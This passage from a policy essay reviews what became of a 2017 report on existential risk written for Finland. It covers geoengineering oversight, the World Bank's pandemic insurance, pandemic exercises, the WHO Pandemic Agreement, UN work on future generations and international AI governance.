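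SCoPEx had more oversight than almost any comparable proposal, and it released nothing. Make Sunsets, a small American company, had no such oversight when it launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022. It later sold "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. Mexico announced a ban on such experiments only after these launches, in January 2023. A year later it was discussing how to write the ban into domestic law, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2024).

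In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to test equipment for brightening clouds. City officials, who said they had not known enough about the work beforehand, stopped it within weeks, and the council refused permission to resume. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned releasing substances into the air to alter temperature or sunlight. Support for these laws came partly from unfounded fears of "chemtrails", supposedly toxic trails sprayed secretly from aircraft. Unlike the rules the report proposed, these bans do not try to separate useful research from reckless projects.

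Britain has come closer to what the report recommended. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate. Five of the 21 projects it announced in May 2025 included small outdoor experiments. One would use a balloon to expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere, then bring the samples back. ARIA requires a published environmental assessment and local consultation before outdoor work, and has an independent committee to oversee it. These safeguards resemble the Oxford Principles on public involvement, openness and independent assessment, but they bind only projects ARIA funds.

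ARIA also funds the kind of research Halstead favoured. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies of how decisions about deployment might unfold. Politics, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive the negotiations more than concern about the climate, and participants often overlooked scientific experts. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that led both studies, also published *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), which contains four scenarios for 2036 that policymakers can use to test possible arrangements for SRM. The 2017 report proposed scenario planning for pandemics but not for SRM, where it would probably have been useful too.

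Voluntary codes have also developed, including the ethical principles for climate intervention research that the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, published in 2024. Scientists can follow them without waiting for a treaty, as the report suggested, but companies can ignore them, which matters more as private investment grows. Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025, over five times the $11 million that the report said all SRM research received in a year.

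So governance has not generally come before experiments. But the report called for prior international rules only for some outdoor tests, such as those that could harm another country, and the known releases have been far too small to do so. The more serious failure is that states still have not agreed how to handle a larger test if someone proposes one.

In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that the field was emerging from obscurity but was deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. DSG's leaders attended and had mixed feelings about the field's direction (DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*). A month later, ARIA said there was still no agreement on who would decide whether to use such technologies,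 who would control them, or on what terms.

### The case for a non-use agreement

Some researchers think trying to govern SRM research is a mistake. In 2022 a group of academics called for an international non-use agreement, under which governments would stop funding the development of SRM, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and promise not to deploy it. By 2024 more than 500 scholars from 67 countries had signed, according to Biermann and Gupta, and more than 1,900 civil society organisations had endorsed the idea.

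Biermann and Gupta argue that no existing institution could fairly control the global temperature. A few powerful countries would set it, poorer countries would live with the side effects, and wealthy emitters would have an excuse to delay cutting emissions. They do not consider research neutral, because it builds the technology and creates a group of people with a stake in using it. They also suggest moving the debate to the UN General Assembly, where developing countries have a majority. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports researchers' legal argument that international law already weighs against using the technology.

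The main reply is that SRM has to be compared with dangerous warming, not with a safe climate. Daniel Bodansky, a specialist in climate law, told Scientific American in 2019 that it was inconsistent to call warming humanity's biggest problem and then refuse even to research SRM because it might pose risks. The 2017 report similarly warned against rejecting the technology too early. A ban might also mean that a government that panics later uses a method nobody has studied properly.

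Much depends on whether research makes deployment more likely and whether refusing to do it would make deployment less likely, but there is little evidence on either. Opposition can stop a public experiment, as when Harvard cancelled its project, but a small company can go ahead anyway, as Make Sunsets did. A non-use agreement would need monitoring and enforcement to deal with such companies, so its supporters need international governance as much as the researchers do. The report wrongly assumed that this governance would mainly be about how to do research well, when many governments first want to settle whether to allow research.

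### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The report recommended more funding for the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was meant to get money to poor countries quickly. The facility's insurance began in July 2017, with cover of about $425 million.

The insurance paid nothing during the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. More than 2,200 people died, but the insurance's rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The facility's separate cash fund sent about $61 million.

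The insurance from the World Bank's pandemic facility could not pay out for a coronavirus until twelve weeks after the start of an outbreak, and the outbreak also had to meet tests for deaths, international spread and continued growth. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the company that calculated the payments did not confirm until mid-April that the outbreak had met the conditions. The payout was $195.84 million for 64 of the world's poorest countries, an average of about $3 million each. The World Bank dropped plans for a second version of the facility and closed the original in 2021.

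Enlarging the facility would therefore have provided more money, but no sooner. The report had noted one limitation, that the insurance would help with an engineered pandemic only if its conditions were broad enough. The conditions were too narrow, because the policy covered particular families of viruses, including influenza, coronaviruses and Ebola's family, but not smallpox. An outbreak of vaccine-resistant smallpox, which the report had used as an example of what laboratories could make, would have triggered no payment.

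Two other pieces of the report's advice have held up better. The Global Priorities Project suggested rapid-access cash for the WHO as an alternative to enlarging the facility, and the WHO could use this cash without waiting for an insurance formula to trigger a payout. It also said that improving poorer countries' health systems was perhaps more important than emergency finance. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, mainly pays for such preparation, though COVID-19 is a much more obvious reason for this shift than a sentence in the report.

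### Pandemic exercises

The four exercises below each did some of what the report had proposed.

| Exercise | International? | Engineered pathogen? | Health and security officials together? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clade X, Johns Hopkins, May 2018 | No, players acted as advisers to an American president | Yes, a virus altered by a terrorist group | Yes, though mostly former officials | Recommendations for the United States, with no clear change in policy |
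| Event 201, Johns Hopkins and partners, October 2019 | Yes | No, a coronavirus that spread from animals | Partly, with many players from business | Recommendations on cooperation with business, overtaken by COVID-19 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative and Munich Security Conference, March 2021 | Yes | Yes, an altered monkeypox virus | Yes, as individual experts and leaders | The organisers developed a proposal for investigating outbreaks of unknown origin |
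| Exercise Polaris, WHO, April 2025 | Yes, more than 15 countries | No, a fictional new virus | Mainly health officials | A trial of the WHO's scheme for coordinating emergency staff, with no clear wider reform |

The 2021 exercise is the closest match to what the report recommended. Its players had to respond to an attack that they at first mistook for a natural outbreak, a difficulty the report said existing plans neglected. In the scenario, the virus killed 270 million people. But the players took part as individuals and were not testing a plan their governments had agreed. In Polaris, real emergency officials practised working across borders, but the outbreak did not require them to look for an attacker.

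Event 201 tempers the hope, expressed in the report, that exercises would make countries aware of poor preparation. It took place about two months before doctors in Wuhan identified the first COVID-19 patients, and its scenario included travel restrictions, shortages of medical supplies and misinformation. Governments had no time to act on the lessons, so the exercise can't show whether they would have done so. Still, it shows that even an accurate rehearsal is of little use unless someone with money and authority follows it up.

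Pandemic exercises have also fed conspiracy theories, a problem the report did not discuss. Some people treated Event 201 as evidence that its organisers had planned COVID-19, and when monkeypox spread internationally in 2022, they treated the 2021 exercise as evidence that its organisers had planned that outbreak. Organisers now have a reason to be careful about how they publicise realistic scenarios, although secrecy would probably increase suspicion.

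Johns Hopkins researchers did not need a suggestion from Oxford to run Clade X or Event 201, because they had already helped run Dark Winter, a well-known smallpox exercise, in 2001.

### The Pandemic Agreement and the Biological Weapons Convention

COVID-19 also led governments to attempt the kind of slow reform the report had advised working around. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiation. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

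The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, and it will then need 60 ratifications (PAHO 2025). Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the assembly gave them up to another year. In November 2026 member states repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

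The dispute is over a proposed exchange in which countries where outbreaks begin would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want legally binding contracts, signed when a user receives the material. In September negotiators were still discussing basic matters such as the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO*). The draft definition covers any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Read literally, that would include an engineered pathogen, so the annex could help with the report's concern about engineered pandemics, though they are not the annex's main purpose. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which limits how much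 the agreement could do.

Progress on the Biological Weapons Convention has been slow too. Its members set up a working group in December 2022 to suggest ways to strengthen it. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August 2026 session the group had five negotiating days left to complete its final report, due to go to a review conference in 2027. Delegates had made progress on a body to follow developments in science and technology, partly by moving into smaller groups, but remained far apart on controls over transfers of biological materials and equipment. Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, and others want to keep the right to refuse transfers that could help someone make a weapon.

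The talks also cover the convention's duty to assist a country after an attack, which the report suggested more planning could help put into practice. That duty applies only once the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the convention has endangered the country. A permanent member could veto such a decision, and in an engineered pandemic the council might not know for months whether there had been an attack. The smaller group proposed in the report would plan in advance and so avoid some of this delay, but only for countries that trust each other enough to join.

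## International attention to existential risk since 2017, and the report's influence

Governments and UN officials talk about existential risk far more than in 2017, but they have made almost nobody responsible for reducing it. The report's third recommendation was to build international attention through declarations, reports, training, representatives for future generations and a UN office. World leaders have since adopted a declaration on future generations, and the UN's disaster office has commissioned work on extreme risks. But the UN has not funded its planned representative for future generations and has no office for existential risk.

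### A declaration but no envoy

In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for reforming international cooperation. He proposed a declaration on future generations and a special envoy to speak for them. The envoy would do much the same work as the high commissioner the UN had considered in 2013.

World leaders adopted the declaration in September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Negotiators had contested every sentence for months, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). In *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026), Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, calls the declaration the first intergovernmental agreement to enshrine the interests of people not yet born.

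In 1997 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, declared that the existence of humankind was under threat and that present generations should try to preserve it. The Global Priorities Project quoted this declaration in its report. The UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations probably carries more political weight, because heads of state and government adopted it at the General Assembly, the forum the Project had considered most suitable. The leaders also acknowledged rising catastrophic and existential risks near the start of the Pact for the Future. The Project had hoped for a resolution that would highlight the possibility of human extinction, identify areas of concern and express a wish to act. The Pact comes fairly close to this, but it covers many other subjects and is not legally binding.

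The plan to appoint an envoy has gone less well. In October 2024 Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, said that Guterres intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks". But Tilbury reports that in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and the proposed UN budget for 2026 left it out. The UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and continuing reforms. Refusing to fund the post broke no promise, because states had only taken note of Guterres's proposal in the declaration.

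The Secretary-General's office is setting up a network of staff across UN bodies to encourage long-term thinking, and planned the network's first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a group of supportive states. The General Assembly will review the declaration in 2028.

The European Union has moved faster. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations and put a commissioner in charge of it. But as Tilbury describes it, the strategy is about policymaking, education, jobs, housing, health care and regional differences. The 2017 report had warned that representatives of future generations might focus on issues less neglected than existential risk, and the strategy seems to confirm this.

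A more encouraging example is a group of British parliamentarians interested in future generations, which began work in January 2018, according to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*. Its founders had argued that such a group should cover existential risk as well as the rights of future people. *The Long View* (2021), edited by Cargill and John, reports that the group grew to 75 parliamentarians and pressed Parliament to set up a committee on risk assessment, with only about one year of full-time work by one person. This account comes from a chapter by one of the group's coordinators, so it may be generous. Still, it suggests that a few people with time to work on the subject can achieve more than a declaration with no staff.

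### Extreme risks in disaster planning

The Global Priorities Project complained that the Sendai Framework, the UN's main agreement on disasters, did not discuss existential risks. It suggested the UN's disaster-reduction office as one possible home for a small team. In 2023 that office worked with the International Science Council on a briefing note about hazards that could be catastrophic or existential. The two bodies also commissioned a background review from researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Sundaram and Mani published it as *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

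The review introduces the field to disaster specialists. Sundaram and Mani explain that researchers have not settled on definitions, though they often count the loss of at least 10% of the world's population as a global catastrophe. Humanity might recover from such a loss, but could not recover from an existential catastrophe. An official who plans for floods and earthquakes can use this distinction without accepting any particular view about the value of the distant future.

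Sundaram and Mani also show how narrow the field is. One large database contained 455 academic documents on "existential risk" up to 2024, and the number published each year rose sharply from around 2010. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of recent literature on existential and global catastrophic risk, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. Sundaram and Mani found no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly devoted to these risks, although Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier listed an institute for "global survivability" at Kyoto University. The figures are rough because much of the field's work appears outside academic journals, but the imbalance is too large for counting errors to explain.

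Neither the note nor the review requires any government to act, but in the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the government to assess such risks and account for them in national disaster planning. According to the free-riding argument, countries will do too little alone. The Act is only a small exception, since assessing a risk costs far less than reducing one.

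The UN still has no office for existential risk. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), first published in 2019, found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. The UN's newer initiatives deal separately with future generations, disasters and AI, so they don't fill this gap.

A UN office for existential risk would need money and authority to be effective. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote, the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff, while the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had around 500. The new office could easily have ended up like the biological weapons unit.

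### AI becomes a main subject of diplomacy

Rhodes and Kemp also found that international law did not directly govern the development of human-level AI, which they called the most neglected area of international AI law. There is still no treaty on it, but it is no longer neglected. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all 193 member states, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*.

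The panel's job is to give every country the same evidence. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users, and that the technology was moving faster than governments could adapt (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). The Dialogue first met in Geneva that July, and GDN Online reported that the meeting was not meant to produce a treaty. Attending therefore did not commit governments to any limits on AI, and the panel's findings are not binding.

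The 2017 report used climate change as its model for this kind of process. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement 27 years after setting up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Shared evidence probably helped them agree, but on that timetable they would not reach an AI agreement until the 2050s.

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General cannot force states to adopt a framework. Even the modest protocol against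 blinding lasers took twelve years, so missing the one-year deadline would not mean that the effort had permanently failed.

The next day Guterres took the argument to the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common minimum standards for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking their risks. He also said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2017 report had said it was unclear whether the council's responsibility for peace and security covered existential risk to humanity as a whole. Because the debate was about technology and conflict, Guterres could raise the risks of AI without settling that question.

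The Barbados summit also showed that many countries want access to AI as much as protection from it. Its closing document urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but did not commit them to a specific sum. Participants wanted shared pools of computing power and an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The dispute over pathogens and vaccines is similar, because poorer countries are asked to cooperate against a danger while others hold most of the technology. They may therefore be reluctant to support a framework that covers only safety.

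More frequent use of the word "existential" does not always mean that people accept the report's concept. In September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Inequality would not normally meet the report's definition, so Guterres seems to have meant something closer to "extremely serious".

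In the same remarks, he explained his concern about AI by citing warnings from people who build it. Those warnings and the technology's rapid progress are much more likely to have caused the diplomacy of 2025 and 2026 than the report, which made no proposal on AI. That diplomacy does show that the report could have recommended an international panel to gather evidence on AI, which would have fitted its general preference for building knowledge and institutions first.

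### The danger of treating existential risk as a security matter

More attention could also do harm. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) responds to political scientist Nathan Sears's proposal to make humanity's survival a goal of security policy. It uses securitisation theory, which studies what happens when leaders present an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the public accepts this, leaders can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

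Hobson and Corry worry about applying this way of thinking to humanity as a whole. Somebody has to decide what humanity's interests are, and the most powerful states are in the best position to do so. Talk of a single humanity can also hide that some people create far more risk than others, and some are far more exposed to it.

They add that a risk is vaguer than a threat. A threat is direct and close, but almost any condition that makes future harm possible can count as a risk, so protective measures have no obvious stopping point. Their example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless countries coordinated in the right way. They think this reasoning leads towards surveillance of the whole planet and policing people before they commit any crime. They worry that a global security elite would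 claim to protect everyone while strengthening existing hierarchies.

This criticism applies only partly to the 2017 report. None of its recommendations calls for emergency powers, and it says that frameworks "genuinely owned by the whole world" would be more valuable in the long run. It also warns that efforts to raise awareness are hard to reverse, and advises anyone planning a large campaign to consult widely first.

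But the report suggests that pandemic planning start among close allies. A few rich states could then still decide what counts as a danger and invite everyone else to join later, as Hobson and Corry fear.

The warning about awareness has proved sensible. A Government of Canada (2023) publication reported growing scepticism about existential risk, including its philosophical foundations and the motives of some prominent supporters. Endorsements from technology billionaires had publicised the idea but may also have made it easier to dismiss as the concern of a small, wealthy group.

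Guterres has tried to avoid this problem in AI diplomacy. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI (UN News' *Guterres* (2026)). The Global Dialogue follows that principle by being open to every state, but it has no power over the companies and governments that build the most advanced systems. If they settle the important questions among themselves, including everyone in the UN's discussions will not do much to spread power.

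### Evidence of the report's own influence

Attention to existential risk has grown since 2017, but that growth alone does not show that the report caused any of it, and there is little direct evidence that it did. The embassy launch and the authors' session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy before publication show that they could reach officials, but not that the finished report changed anyone's mind.

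Sebastian Farquhar, the lead author, told Cherwell in February 2017 that the team intended to work further with the Finnish government and others to implement all three recommendations. His statement does not show that Finland had agreed to this plan, and a ministry can fund a report without accepting its conclusions.

Hiski Haukkala, whom the authors thanked for comments, later described how hard it is for a foreign ministry to use such advice. In a chapter of Cargill and John's collection, he recalls that Finland's foreign ministry hired him for long-term strategic thinking but soon treated him as extra staff for more immediate work. He concludes that diplomatic services do not really know how to use slower, long-term thinking.

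Haukkala also thought the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future, which the report had offered as a model, was too far from daily policymaking to make a crucial difference. His account is one person's experience, and he does not discuss what happened to the report. But it suggests that the report's advice could easily have been overlooked, even in the ministry that paid for it. His notes cite Toby Ord's later book *The Precipice* (2020), but not the report.

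Citations provide a little more evidence of the report's influence. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh name it as a notable example of early steps to tackle existential risk at the policy level. This shows that specialists knew of the report and thought it worth mentioning, but it is much weaker evidence than a government adopting one of its proposals would be. Their judgement is also not independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh had commented on the report, and Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote it, had commented on drafts of their article.

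*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) by one of its researchers (Sandberg, 2024), also lists the report as an example of practical policy work but does not credit it with any result. Sandberg admits that the history is not unbiased, and he readily describes the institute's other successes. He would probably have mentioned a clear change in policy if the report had led to one.

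Sandberg gives much stronger evidence of influence for Ord, an FHI philosopher who had also commented on the report. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, and helped with the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. A British prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* in a speech to the General Assembly. So ideas from the same Oxford circle did reach the UN, apparently mainly through Ord's advice and book. Nothing in Sandberg's account suggests that the 2017 report was necessary for this.

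The loss of the organisations behind the report probably reduced its influence. The Centre for Effective Altruism merged the Global Priorities Project into its other teams in 2016, then moved its policy work to FHI to focus on other projects (*CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017)). FHI grew to around 40 staff, but Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020. FHI's AI governance team left in 2021 to become an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

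Sandberg blames the closure on university bureaucracy, though the faculty might describe it differently. The timing was bad for the report's third recommendation. The report predicted that efforts to build attention would stall several times before succeeding, so the recommendation needed people who would keep trying. The report also expressed hope that an expert in the international community would set up an advocacy group. By the time world leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, neither organisation behind the Global Priorities Project was still doing its policy work.

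Several of the authors did continue to work on related problems:

- **Owen Cotton-Barratt** led an FHI programme, launched in 2018, that gave young researchers two years to work on large questions about humanity's future. He also co-wrote a 2020 paper on combining prevention, response and resilience against extinction.
- **Haydn Belfield** co-wrote *Future Proof* (2021), a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a government minister mentioned favourably in a speech.
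- **Andrew Snyder-Beattie** co-wrote a 2019 study that used fossil evidence to limit how high the natural risk of human extinction could be. It supported the 2017 report's view that human activity is the greater danger.
- **Stefan Schubert** worked on the Centre for Effective Altruism's research team in 2017, which increasingly concentrated on explaining existing ideas to a wider audience.

This later work may have benefited from contacts and experience the authors gained while writing the report for Finland. But all four already worked on existential risk or closely related questions before then, so their careers are weak evidence that the report changed what anyone did.
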